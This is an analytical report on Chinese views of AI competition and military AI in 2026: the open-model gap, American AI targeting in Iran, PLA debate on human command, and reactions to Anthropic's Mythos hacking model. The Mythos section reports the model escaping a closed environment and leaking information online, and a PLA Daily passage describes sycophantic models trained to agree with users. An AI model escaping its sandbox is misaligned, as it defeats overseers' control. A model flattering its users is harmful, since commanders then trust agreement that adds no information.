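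Finally, Epoch and Raschka compare open models with closed ones, not China with America. The best open models are currently Chinese, so the two comparisons are nearly the same, but a strong Chinese model that its developer kept closed would not count. None of the measurements includes models that American laboratories have built but not released, which worried Tang in January. The gap between the laboratories is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published figures, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

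The cybersecurity figure is more useful than the 3 per cent for judging the army's position, because it measures the gap in a military skill, in months. A lag of six or seven months could matter in hacking, where a defender may need only weeks to repair a fault.

### From January's caution to December

The mood in China improved quickly after the summit, mainly because Chinese companies kept releasing strong models. On 15 June, Zhipu published GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. That looked more attractive because, days earlier, Washington had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had shut off access worldwide.

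On 18 June a user on X asked when a Chinese model would reach the level of Fable. Teortaxes, an independent AI blogger, expected it in November or December. Elon Musk wrote "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". 华尔街见闻 noted that Tang gave no date, but the headlines were more definite. Morales (2026), in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*, and Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, took Tang to mean before the end of the year. One headline for Udinmwen (2026), *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, changed the target to "Mythos-class". That was a harder promise than Tang's, because Mythos is the restricted counterpart of Fable and is known above all for hacking.

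Tang had sounded much gloomier in January, but the two statements are compatible. In June he was predicting when a Chinese company would reach a level Anthropic had already reached, and he did not predict where Anthropic would be by then. He was also replying in public to a rival about a product his company had just launched.

In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that, on Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but lost to Fable 5. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence had measured the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. It also quotes Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea as saying Kimi showed that Zhipu's success was "not a one-off".

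In October Zhang Yaqin, one of the critics of language models, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind the United States before DeepSeek and was now two to three months behind. His second figure is close to Raschka's but shorter than both of Epoch's. Tang was more reserved in the same article, saying that China still had to catch up in advanced chips, basic AI design and the wider technology ecosystem, and needed more breakthroughs of its own.

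The modest version of Tang's forecast came true. No public closed model before Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337, so the Chinese model had passed June's Fable 5 on that index by 4 November. That was within the period Teortaxes had predicted and well before the one Musk had predicted. Moonshot, rather than Tang's own company, made the model. Musk had also said that test scores were the easier part and that real usefulness would take longer, and an index of test scores can't show whether he was right about usefulness.

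The claim about Mythos had not come true by early December. Raschka compared only publicly available models, which excludes Mythos. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the best open model in October at about the level of closed models from the spring, before Mythos 5 existed.

The evidence for Tang's January warning is mixed. Epoch AI's measure of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in the first months of 2026, which fits a slowly widening gap. The British cybersecurity tests and Bloomberg's percentages both suggest a narrowing one.

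## American use of AI in war, and who should command

In 2026 Chinese officers could watch the United States use AI in a war. Its armed forces relied heavily on AI against Iran and, according to press reports, also used it in Venezuela.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that American staffs used the Maven Smart System, which merges data from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

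The first day's pace of a thousand targets, or one every 86 seconds, is a poor measure of what AI contributed. Planners had probably chosen many of those targets before the war, and the pace also depended on the supply of aircraft and missiles. The average over the month was about 430 a day, although the staffs presumably had the same software throughout.

On the first day, bombs also hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. In September, the Chinese portal 中华网 relayed a Bloomberg report that the US military had used AI in deciding on this strike. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the investigation. Their account doesn't establish that AI picked the school, because an analyst could have put it on the target list and used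 AI for some other step.

Much less is public about Venezuela. Chinese officials and foreign analysts refer to reports that American forces used AI there, but do not describe what the AI did.

### A "turning point"

On 23 April a commentary in PLA Daily said that AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point". The commentator wrote that the Americans had for the first time used AI at every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing the results. He argued that this had "practically demonstrated and validated" AI's military value, and that the PLA had to adopt the technology faster to gain the advantage in future wars. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* gives an account of the commentary in English.

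The civilian state outlet 川观新闻, a news service of the newspaper Sichuan Daily, similarly claimed that the conflict was the first in which large AI models had worked at the centre of command and throughout the combat system. Klare's account supports the parts of this claim about identifying targets and planning. Whether the conflict was the first is harder to check, because armies seldom publish which steps they automated in earlier wars.

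"Validated" is too strong a word for what anyone could know in April, when the war was still going on. A high number of strikes shows only that the Americans could hit many targets. In June, when Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding, Xinhua called the war a strategic failure for the United States. It reported that Iran's government remained firmly in place and that its missile forces had not been substantially weakened. Xinhua has an incentive to describe an American war as a failure, but O'Connor's account in November was also bleak, with Iran still striking American forces in the region and few oil tankers risking the Strait of Hormuz.

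Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that targeting systems exist to produce as many valuable targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused this with the separate question of whether more strikes bring victory. PLA Daily and Xinhua can therefore both be right, since an army can become much better at hitting targets and still lose sight of what the strikes are for. But if Iran's missile forces did survive 13,000 strikes in good order, the campaign is weaker evidence for the value of AI targeting than the April commentary suggests.

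The commentator's recommendations were mainly about battlefield awareness. He pointed to existing systems for "active early warning", which identify and track targets, raise alerts and predict the enemy's intentions. A country would want such systems if it expected to attack, or if it had just watched an opponent hit a thousand targets in a day and wondered how it would cope.

On 1 April, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) reported in *PLA Watch #18* a marked increase in PLA articles on AI in war, which they thought the American operations in Iran had probably encouraged. Several articles linked AI to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which each side tries to complete first. A side that needs an hour to decide, rather than ten minutes, may be responding to a position the enemy has already left.

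### The ministry's warning

Six weeks before the April commentary, the defence ministry criticised the same American operations. On 11 March a reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about Venezuela, Iran and the Pentagon's demand that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their models. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare.

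Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, to using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, and to letting it "excessively affect war decisions". He said that giving algorithms power over life and death would weaken ethical restraint and accountability and might lead to a loss of control like the one in the film *The Terminator*. He also opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance".

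The ministry published Jiang's answer in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ. In English, he says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text lacks that sentence and says only that people should take the leading role (*zhudao*) in military uses of AI, which leaves more room for a weapon that acts by itself within limits set by an officer. China Daily (2026) put the stricter English wording in its opening sentence, so foreign readers saw a firmer commitment than Chinese readers did.

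### Whether the two positions conflict

Morris and colleagues call the ministry's criticism hypocritical, because the PLA is developing AI for war and will almost certainly use it. The April commentary, which appeared three weeks after they wrote, is further evidence for their view, as are the PLA tenders in which Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools to generate deepfakes and choose targets for psychological warfare. These requests show that the PLA wants to use AI aggressively, but not that it would let an algorithm decide whom to kill, which was Jiang's subject.

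The two positions are consistent if the PLA wants machines to find targets and propose plans while an officer authorises each strike. Jiang's wording allows this, since he objected only to "excessive" influence on decisions. Morris and colleagues also found that PLA articles regularly call for more autonomy alongside human supervision and clear limits of responsibility.

How much this supervision means depends on how much time an officer has for each decision. Suppose a staff has to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take seven officers working round the clock, and may be enough for them to notice that a building is a school. At one minute each, a single post could approve all of them with a person still formally in charge of every decision, but that person could probably do little more than glance at the machine's recommendation. Neither the ministry nor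 PLA Daily has stated a minimum review time.

The promise in the ministry's English text is the hardest to keep. Chinese engineers want drones that keep operating when jamming cuts the link to headquarters, but an officer can't then give them permission to fire. The drones must either hold fire or act on authority given before launch. An army could call that prior authority human control, but then the United States could say the same of most of its own autonomous weapons.

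Jiang's criticism of the Americans was also partly speculative. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes AI in the US Army as a "virtual staff" that leaves the final decision to a human commander. The quarrel with Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of going further, but it doesn't show that algorithms made lethal decisions in Iran. The charge of hypocrisy is fair with regard to tone, since the ministry condemned a campaign that the army newspaper soon held up as a model. But the public record doesn't show that either country has let algorithms make lethal decisions in the way Jiang described.

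Foreign and Chinese participants raised similar worries in September at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference. Panellists said AI had dangerously shortened the time governments and armies have to make decisions (Chu, 2026, *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*). China and the United States were preparing for a summit at the time but still disagreed about how to control military AI, including in nuclear weapons.

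### Counting the promise of human command

PLA writers have insisted for years that a human must command. In a study published in August 2026, Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, measured how often they do so. He used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control from more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. He then searched these for combinations of words and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming human authority if it gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

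| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share that affirm it | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |
| Link AI to training data or its quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

The affirmation grew only a little faster than the coverage. If the share of articles containing it had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025. Growth in coverage therefore explains 72 of the 108 additional articles, and more frequent affirmation explains the other 36. Chance alone would produce a change in the share at least this large about one time in ten.

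The first row is also a loose comparison, because it includes any article that mentions a drone. Lim reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. Affirmations of human command grew only slightly faster than that, since tripling the original 45 would already give 135. His finding that enthusiasm for AI did not crowd out the promise of human command therefore holds, but there is little evidence that PLA Daily became more insistent on it. Concern about data grew much faster.

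Keyword counts can also misclassify articles, because PLA writers often describe a progression from a human "in the loop", who approves each action, to one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and finally to one "out of the loop". An article that anticipates the last stage will usually mention the first, and a keyword search could count that mention as support for keeping a human in the loop. Lim says his counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain language and are no substitute for reading each article.

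The articles defend human command on grounds of ability and responsibility. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported that an article on New Year's Eve 2024 called human autonomy and creativity indispensable on the battlefield. This argument from ability weakens as models get better at planning. A 2025 article that Lim quotes argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war, which would remain true even if a machine planned better than any general. But a commander can bear responsibility without understanding the plan, because a court can punish an officer for whatever plan he signed.

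Lim also found that the articles defend human command in operational language, about commanders and battlefields, more than 20 times as often as in the language of party control. He warns against making too much of this, because an officer who defends the commander's role in professional terms may also be protecting his profession from political interference.

At least one Chinese experiment has put a machine in command. In May 2024 researchers described an AI commander with "supreme command authority" in large computer wargames at a university in Shijiazhuang. They built it because there weren't enough human commanders for the simulations, according to The EurAsian Times, and they accepted that outside the simulation the party commands the army. The experiment doesn't contradict PLA Daily, but it shows that a shortage of commanders was already a reason to try a machine.

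### Lost trust and flattering machines

One fear among PLA writers about how commanders and machines will work together is the "Tacitus trap," a loss of trust. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote that once a ruler is hated, people hold both his good and his bad actions against him, and Chinese writers use "Tacitus trap" to describe governments that nobody believes any more. Morris and colleagues explain that with military AI, repeated errors or a lack of transparency could destroy confidence in the machine's advice and undermine the authority of commanders who rely on it.

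Most of a system's alarms can be false even if it does well in tests. Suppose it examines 1,000 radar contacts, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm for only 5 per cent of the others, which is about 50. The crew then receives about 59 alarms, most of them false. After a few days they may ignore every alarm, including the real ones. More accurate software helps, and so does telling crews in advance how many false alarms to expect, so that each one does not look like a new failure.

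Models that flatter their users can lead them to trust the models too much. Liu reports that the PLA Daily article of 9 June on sycophantic models blamed the way developers train them. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. The article warned that such a model would also ignore alternatives, which would raise the risk of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

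Suppose a commander is 60 per cent sure that the enemy is withdrawing. If an independent adviser who is right four times out of five agrees, he can reasonably raise his confidence to 86 per cent. A model that agrees with whatever he suggests adds no information, so his confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If he mistakes the model for an independent adviser, he will raise his confidence to 86 per cent anyway and may order a pursuit into an ambush.

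*Digital Yes-Men* (2025), an article by foreign researchers in the journal Global Policy, examined sycophancy in military planning tools a year before PLA Daily did, and looked for its causes in organisations and operations as well as in the technology. Both fears cast doubt on the promise of human command, which protects against a bad recommendation only if the commander forms his own view of the situation and has some idea of when to trust the machine. Knowing when to trust it is mostly a matter of experience.

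### Purges and the supply of commanders

Lim thinks the PLA is losing experience. He says generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were the last men at the top with substantial operational experience. The ministry announced in January 2026 that the two were under investigation, and in September the Politburo expelled both from the party and the military. Five of the seven seats on the CMC are empty, and in August Lim reported that the post of Joint Staff chief was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. He cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have a permanent holder and that interim officers fill nearly half.

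Lim starts from a warning by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul. They believe China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and might use AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with machines. He therefore thinks Xi is removing commanders and counting on AI, even though writers in the army's own newspaper say AI cannot replace them.

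Part of this contradiction is only apparent. PLA Daily insists that a human must hold final authority, and an inexperienced officer can hold it as well as an experienced one. AI that helps a weak officer make better plans doesn't take that authority away, so the newspaper's position is compatible with what Bresnick and his colleagues describe. The editors also wouldn't accept that the PLA has lost good commanders. In an editorial on 23 September, they accused Zhang and Liu of "enormous damage" to the military's political development and combat effectiveness, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). But PLA Daily's position also assumes that the person with final authority can tell when the machine is wrong, and the purges make that assumption harder to sustain.

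Observers disagree about how much ability the PLA has lost. Zhang's combat experience dated from the 1979 border war with Vietnam and included nothing like the campaign in Iran. Dozens of second-line officers have moved into important posts, and the PLA has kept up its weapons tests and increasingly complex exercises. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other posts. Ruby Osman, of the Tony Blair Institute in London, told The Straits Times that the PLA had shielded its routine work from the turmoil, but she found it hard to imagine that an operation as complex as a full-scale attack on Taiwan would be unaffected. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official, replied that removing corrupt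 officers makes the army stronger.

Lim claims that Xi is willing to leave the commission empty, and wrote in August that a single plenary session of the party's Central Committee would be enough to refill it. The committee met from 26 to 29 October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but ABC News reported afterwards that he was still the commission's only member besides Xi. This fits Lim's claim. It also fits the simpler explanation of James Char, a scholar in Singapore, who had told The Straits Times in September that he expected no full panel before the next party congress. That congress will meet in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026).

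The link between the purges and the investment in AI is weaker. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024, and the wargame commander dates from 2024. Both came well before the investigation of Zhang and Liu, although earlier purges had begun by then. The April commentary's reason for buying AI faster, that the Americans had used it, was sufficient on its own. Nouwens suggested in 2025 that continued corruption at the top might lead the PLA to seek AI-enabled command as protection against disloyalty, but this remains a forecast, and the motive differs from compensating for inexperience. Xi may hope that AI will make up for missing generals, but nobody has produced a document in which he or the commission says so.

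Lim's argument about data is stronger. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear have reason to report what the leadership wants to hear, and planning software that relies on their reports will repeat the distortion. Suppose a brigade reports that 90 per cent of its vehicles work when the true figure is 70. A planner who needs 100 working vehicles will send 111, and only about 78 will run. A staff officer who knows the brigade might expect it to exaggerate, but software trained on years of such reports would treat the false figure as normal.

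The problem only affects systems that depend on what people report. Lim points out that software trained on radar or sonar recordings is much less exposed. Some AI could even help. For example, a program that compared readiness reports with fuel use and spare-parts orders might reveal that a brigade was lying, so leaders who distrust their officers would have good reason to buy one.

PLA Daily's writers discuss both the pressure to misreport and the data that military AI learns from, but Lim found no article connecting the two, although he tried several sets of keywords. About 340 articles in his collection link AI to training data or its quality, and the phrase "data fabrication" appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from 6 in all of 2025. Lim leaves open whether the writers have missed the connection or cannot print it. The second is more likely, since the CMC's own disciplinary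 rules of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", and an article that made the connection would have to blame the chairman's campaign for the lies.

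## Claude Mythos and the fear of a cyber gap

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations a limited version for defensive work. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* names eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports a free operating system widely used on servers. More than 40 organisations received access in April, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), but the project had no Chinese members.

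A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider break in. The most valuable kind is a zero-day, which the program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Working by itself, Mythos found one that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, for 16 years. It also got out of a closed computer environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic said that it had not deliberately trained some of these abilities and that they emerged as the model improved in general.

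China's exclusion mattered because Chinese banks, hospitals, power companies and government offices depend on much of the same software as American ones. An organisation with Mythos could find flaws in that software and fix them before anyone else knew about them, or keep them secret and exploit them.

### Technology writers and consultants in April

Few Chinese technology writers openly doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem", although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip export controls and some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI". Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in China, but many programmers there use and like it. GeekPark, an outlet about start-ups, published an article defending the decision to withhold Mythos. Its pseudonymous author thought Anthropic had to reveal the danger so that others would strengthen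 their defences, but could not release the tool without risking disaster.

A writer for Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary for company founders, was much gloomier. The writer said the whole industry had assumed developers would go on selling their best models cheaply to tens of millions of people. But if a model could break into systems on a large scale, its owner might earn more by selling protection to companies it approved of. Lagging rivals could not distil a model they had no access to, and would find it increasingly hard to learn how it solved problems. The writer therefore called it an illusion that other companies, "especially Chinese ones", would soon catch up. The writer added that this shift away from public sales would not happen if progress was too slow or if AI companies still needed the income. Founders who build products on other companies' models have reason to worry about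 losing access to them.

The popular technology account Cyber Zen Heart paid more attention to the price. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, well above its usual rates. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's models had moved far enough ahead to justify a new price band, and thought the decision to restrict access reflected both real concern about safety and a show of pricing power.

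The consumer outlet X.PIN interviewed an anonymous security researcher, who said that if Anthropic's report was true, half the people in his field should jump into a river. He later said he was exaggerating. The published flaws would not let anyone empty a user's Alipay account, he said. He worried instead that people with no training might soon be able to carry out attacks that used to take specialists months. He thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

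China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made the fullest argument about national rivalry. They wrote that Glasswing members could use Mythos to find flaws, share research and improve their defences quickly, while Chinese security companies had to develop everything themselves. They expected the "generational gap" in finding zero-days to widen and to be difficult to close in the short term. They also expected Chinese infrastructure to stay exposed for longer, because its defenders had neither information about the flaws nor guidance on repairing them. They did not estimate the gap in months. The warning may be right, but it also encourages spending by the technology companies and customers that IDC advises.

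### Swords and a Gatling gun

Another Chinese commentator, who described himself as a veteran of the cybersecurity industry, wrote that spring that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had rolled out an automatic Gatling gun. He had read Anthropic's safety report on Mythos and concluded that work that once kept a state's whole hacking team up all night now cost about $50 and required no human labor.

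He feared that an adversary would use such a model to find hundreds of flaws in open-source software and save them for a crisis. China has spent years replacing foreign systems with domestic ones, but he pointed out that the domestic ones contain a lot of the same open-source code. He was also harsh about his own industry, saying that most Chinese security products exist to help customers pass inspections. He said these products compare incoming traffic with a list of known attacks, which is useless against a new attack, and that many customers install patches only once a month.

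He recommended decoys to expose intruders who have already got in, software that learns how each employee normally behaves, and a Chinese model at least as good as Mythos. His industry would sell all of these, so he stood to gain from raising the alarm. Still, someone interested only in sales would probably not have told customers that the products they already own are scrap metal. The essay's greater weakness is that he had not used Mythos, and everything he knew about it came from Anthropic.

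### Anthropic's paper and Jeffrey Ding's reply

On 14 May Anthropic quoted the line about the Gatling gun in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributing it to "one PRC cybersecurity analyst". The quotation appears under the heading "The Mythos Preview wake-up call". It follows more solid evidence: the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, had fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Soon after the quotation, Anthropic writes that people will probably look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI".

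The paper's main argument is about compute. Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but thinks they have far too few chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In Anthropic's view, a lead in compute grows into a lead in everything else, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and AI increasingly helps to develop the next AI. The company says Chinese models were only several months behind because their developers smuggled chips, rented them in foreign data centres and distilled American models.

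Anthropic then describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington closes these routes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does not act, Chinese models stay close behind, and the party uses them in its army, police and economy faster than democracies use theirs. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, the party would have had first access to a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. Anthropic also thinks a close race would make companies on both sides less careful about safety.

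Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends. It also treats Chinese sources unevenly, accepting executives' claims that they badly need American chips but suggesting that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. Officials do have that motive, but so do executives who want Washington to let them buy chips. The estimate about Huawei is better evidence than either group's claims because it is based on planned production, but it compares only two companies. Another estimate in the paper covers both countries and gives America about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens the controls.

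Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compared the paper to religious dogma and attacked seven of its assumptions. One was the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, but the date had since moved to 2028. Ding also rejected the claim that an army can field a new AI ability "in weeks, not years", for which Anthropic had cited a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine. His own research had found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

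Ding expected China to put AI to use more slowly than America. The share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing, for example, is only half the American share. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls become less attractive, because China has time to build its own chips and supply chains. He called the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI a false one, and noted that the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi.

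Ding partly agreed with Anthropic about Mythos. Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities might require a laboratory to report what its model found, which would give the government early access to those findings. But the rules are vague about who has to report, and the industry ministry may be unable to handle the volume. He also doubted that AI would help attackers more than defenders. The US government had early access to Mythos itself. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried it on classified government systems while the public had no access, according to Titcomb (2026), in *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’*.

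Ding's case is strong for weapons and command networks, which take years to build, test and learn to use. It is weaker for software, since the Firefox developers needed only a month to use Mythos well. Later events also undercut his suspicion of short timetables. Before the end of the year, AI had helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The Gatling gun quotation, which Ding did not discuss, is a poor argument for an American lead. The analyst believed Anthropic's report and was frightened by it, and Anthropic then presented his fear as a sign of how powerful its model was. His post shows that one experienced person in the Chinese industry found the report credible and thought his country was unprepared, but it adds no independent information about Mythos. Other April reactions suggest he was not alone, but they too relied on Anthropic. He was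 also making a narrower comparison than the paper implies. He compared people who search for flaws by hand with a machine that does it automatically, not Chinese AI with American AI in general.

### A Chinese version of Mythos

On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, told a cybersecurity conference in Beijing that Mythos was equivalent to a "cyber nuclear weapon", a comparison people in the Chinese industry had been using since April. Zhou said Mythos had made finding vulnerabilities a hundred times faster and much cheaper. American organisations could now use it to scan Chinese systems, while Chinese organisations had no access to the model. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he called this danger "one-way transparency".

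Zhou then introduced his own product, Tulongfeng, as "China's version of Mythos", and a second system that automates defence. His company, 360, is known for antivirus software and also sells security to businesses and the government, so he was advertising his products as well as giving a warning. He sits on China's top political advisory body, where he can voice his views but has no power over policy. Washington has blacklisted 360 since 2020 over alleged links to the Chinese military, and Titcomb reports that earlier in June the Pentagon had called it a contributor to China's defence industry. 360 therefore speaks for the security business and perhaps for some of its state customers, but not for the PLA.

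Zhou acknowledged that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability. He named no test or unit, so this figure cannot be converted into months. He said China could not wait for its models to catch up before it began looking for vulnerabilities. 360 therefore combined a weaker model with databases of known flaws, automated tools and the experience of its specialists. Zhou compared this with organising a professional team instead of raising one genius hacker.

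The approach is reasonable up to a point. Suppose Mythos finds a certain flaw in 40 per cent of its attempts and a weaker model finds it in 10 per cent. Five independent attempts give the weaker model a 41 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.9⁵). But that takes five times as many runs, and China is short of chips. No number of attempts will reveal a flaw beyond the weaker model's capabilities.

360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. The rest may have been waiting for review, but AsiaOne adds that Reuters could not verify any of the figures. The total is also hard to compare with the "thousands" of major vulnerabilities that Anthropic had announced, because it counts a trivial bug the same as one that opens a power station to intruders. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons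 to Claude Mythos* describes a Chinese company's earlier claim to be finding nearly as many flaws as Mythos.

Zhou wanted a Chinese Mythos partly for "reciprocal strategic deterrence", as between nuclear powers. But a government can show that it has missiles without making them useless, whereas if it reveals a vulnerability to prove that it could attack, the other side will fix it. A country with a strong model could still deter others through its general reputation for hacking, though this deterrence would be less certain than the nuclear kind because neither side would know which of its own weapons still worked.

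ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reported at the end of June that security companies and leading state universities were also preparing, by building autonomous AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack.

### Officials' fears

The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarises an August Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese officials were worried about Mythos. The officials saw the model as a possible offensive weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. They were drafting possible responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to China's list of restricted entities. Either measure would do little damage to Anthropic, which has no business in China.

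The report appeared a few weeks before Xi was due to meet President Trump in the United States on 24 September, with talks on AI planned beforehand. People who talk to journalists before a negotiation often want to send the other side a message, in this case that Beijing had a grievance and was ready to retaliate. The fear may still be real, because it matches what the security industry had been saying in public since April.

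Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police, voiced the concern in September. He wrote in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find vulnerabilities and write malicious software. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen thought cybersecurity was entering a phase of "AI versus AI". He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

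Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, or estimate how far behind China was. Hacking was only one of six dangers he listed in what *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) calls a rare official article. He began with political security, and with hostile forces who use AI to spread rumours cheaply. This is natural for a minister whose job is to protect the party, and the threats to political security and from hacking are both arguments for giving his ministry more money and power. He did not mention China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies, although Western researchers have attributed many operations to it.

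The foreign ministry speaks in more general terms. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said China was very likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called this a smear and said that all countries face cyber risks from AI and should agree on new rules through the United Nations (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)).

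The prominent Chinese commentators on Mythos were journalists, consultants, security specialists and civilian officials. None was a PLA author, so their fears are not evidence of what the army thinks. The army newspaper's silence on a subject is hard to interpret, as Lim warns, and officers who work on hacking have more reason than most to keep quiet. The PLA was certainly interested in the subject. It requested a cyber range in July, just over two weeks after Zhou's speech, but the request does not show what it thought of Mythos.

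By then, Anthropic itself had drawn Chinese criticism. On 12 September, Amodei argued in an article that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and called for more restrictions. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) covers the Chinese foreign ministry's reply. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called such talk "hostile" and "groundless".

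A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, gave a more personal view in a blog post the next day, parts of which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and he expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He mourned the loss of his craft but kept working, because other companies' models would make his skills obsolete anyway. His principles also match the strategy of DeepSeek, which gives its models away.

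### Whether such a gap can last

The Chinese case that the gap will last has two parts. Founder Park argued that Chinese developers could not learn from a model without access to it. IDC argued that defenders with access would repair their systems first.

The first part depends on how much Chinese laboratories need to copy. Distillation takes a great many questions and answers, and traffic on the scale that Anthropic alleged against Alibaba would be much harder to hide among a few dozen approved customers, so restricting a model closes one way of catching up. But Toner considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason for Chinese progress. Anthropic's account of Mythos also suggests that some of its hacking skill emerged from general improvement. If so, a Chinese laboratory that builds a generally better model should acquire some of that skill too, without access to Mythos.

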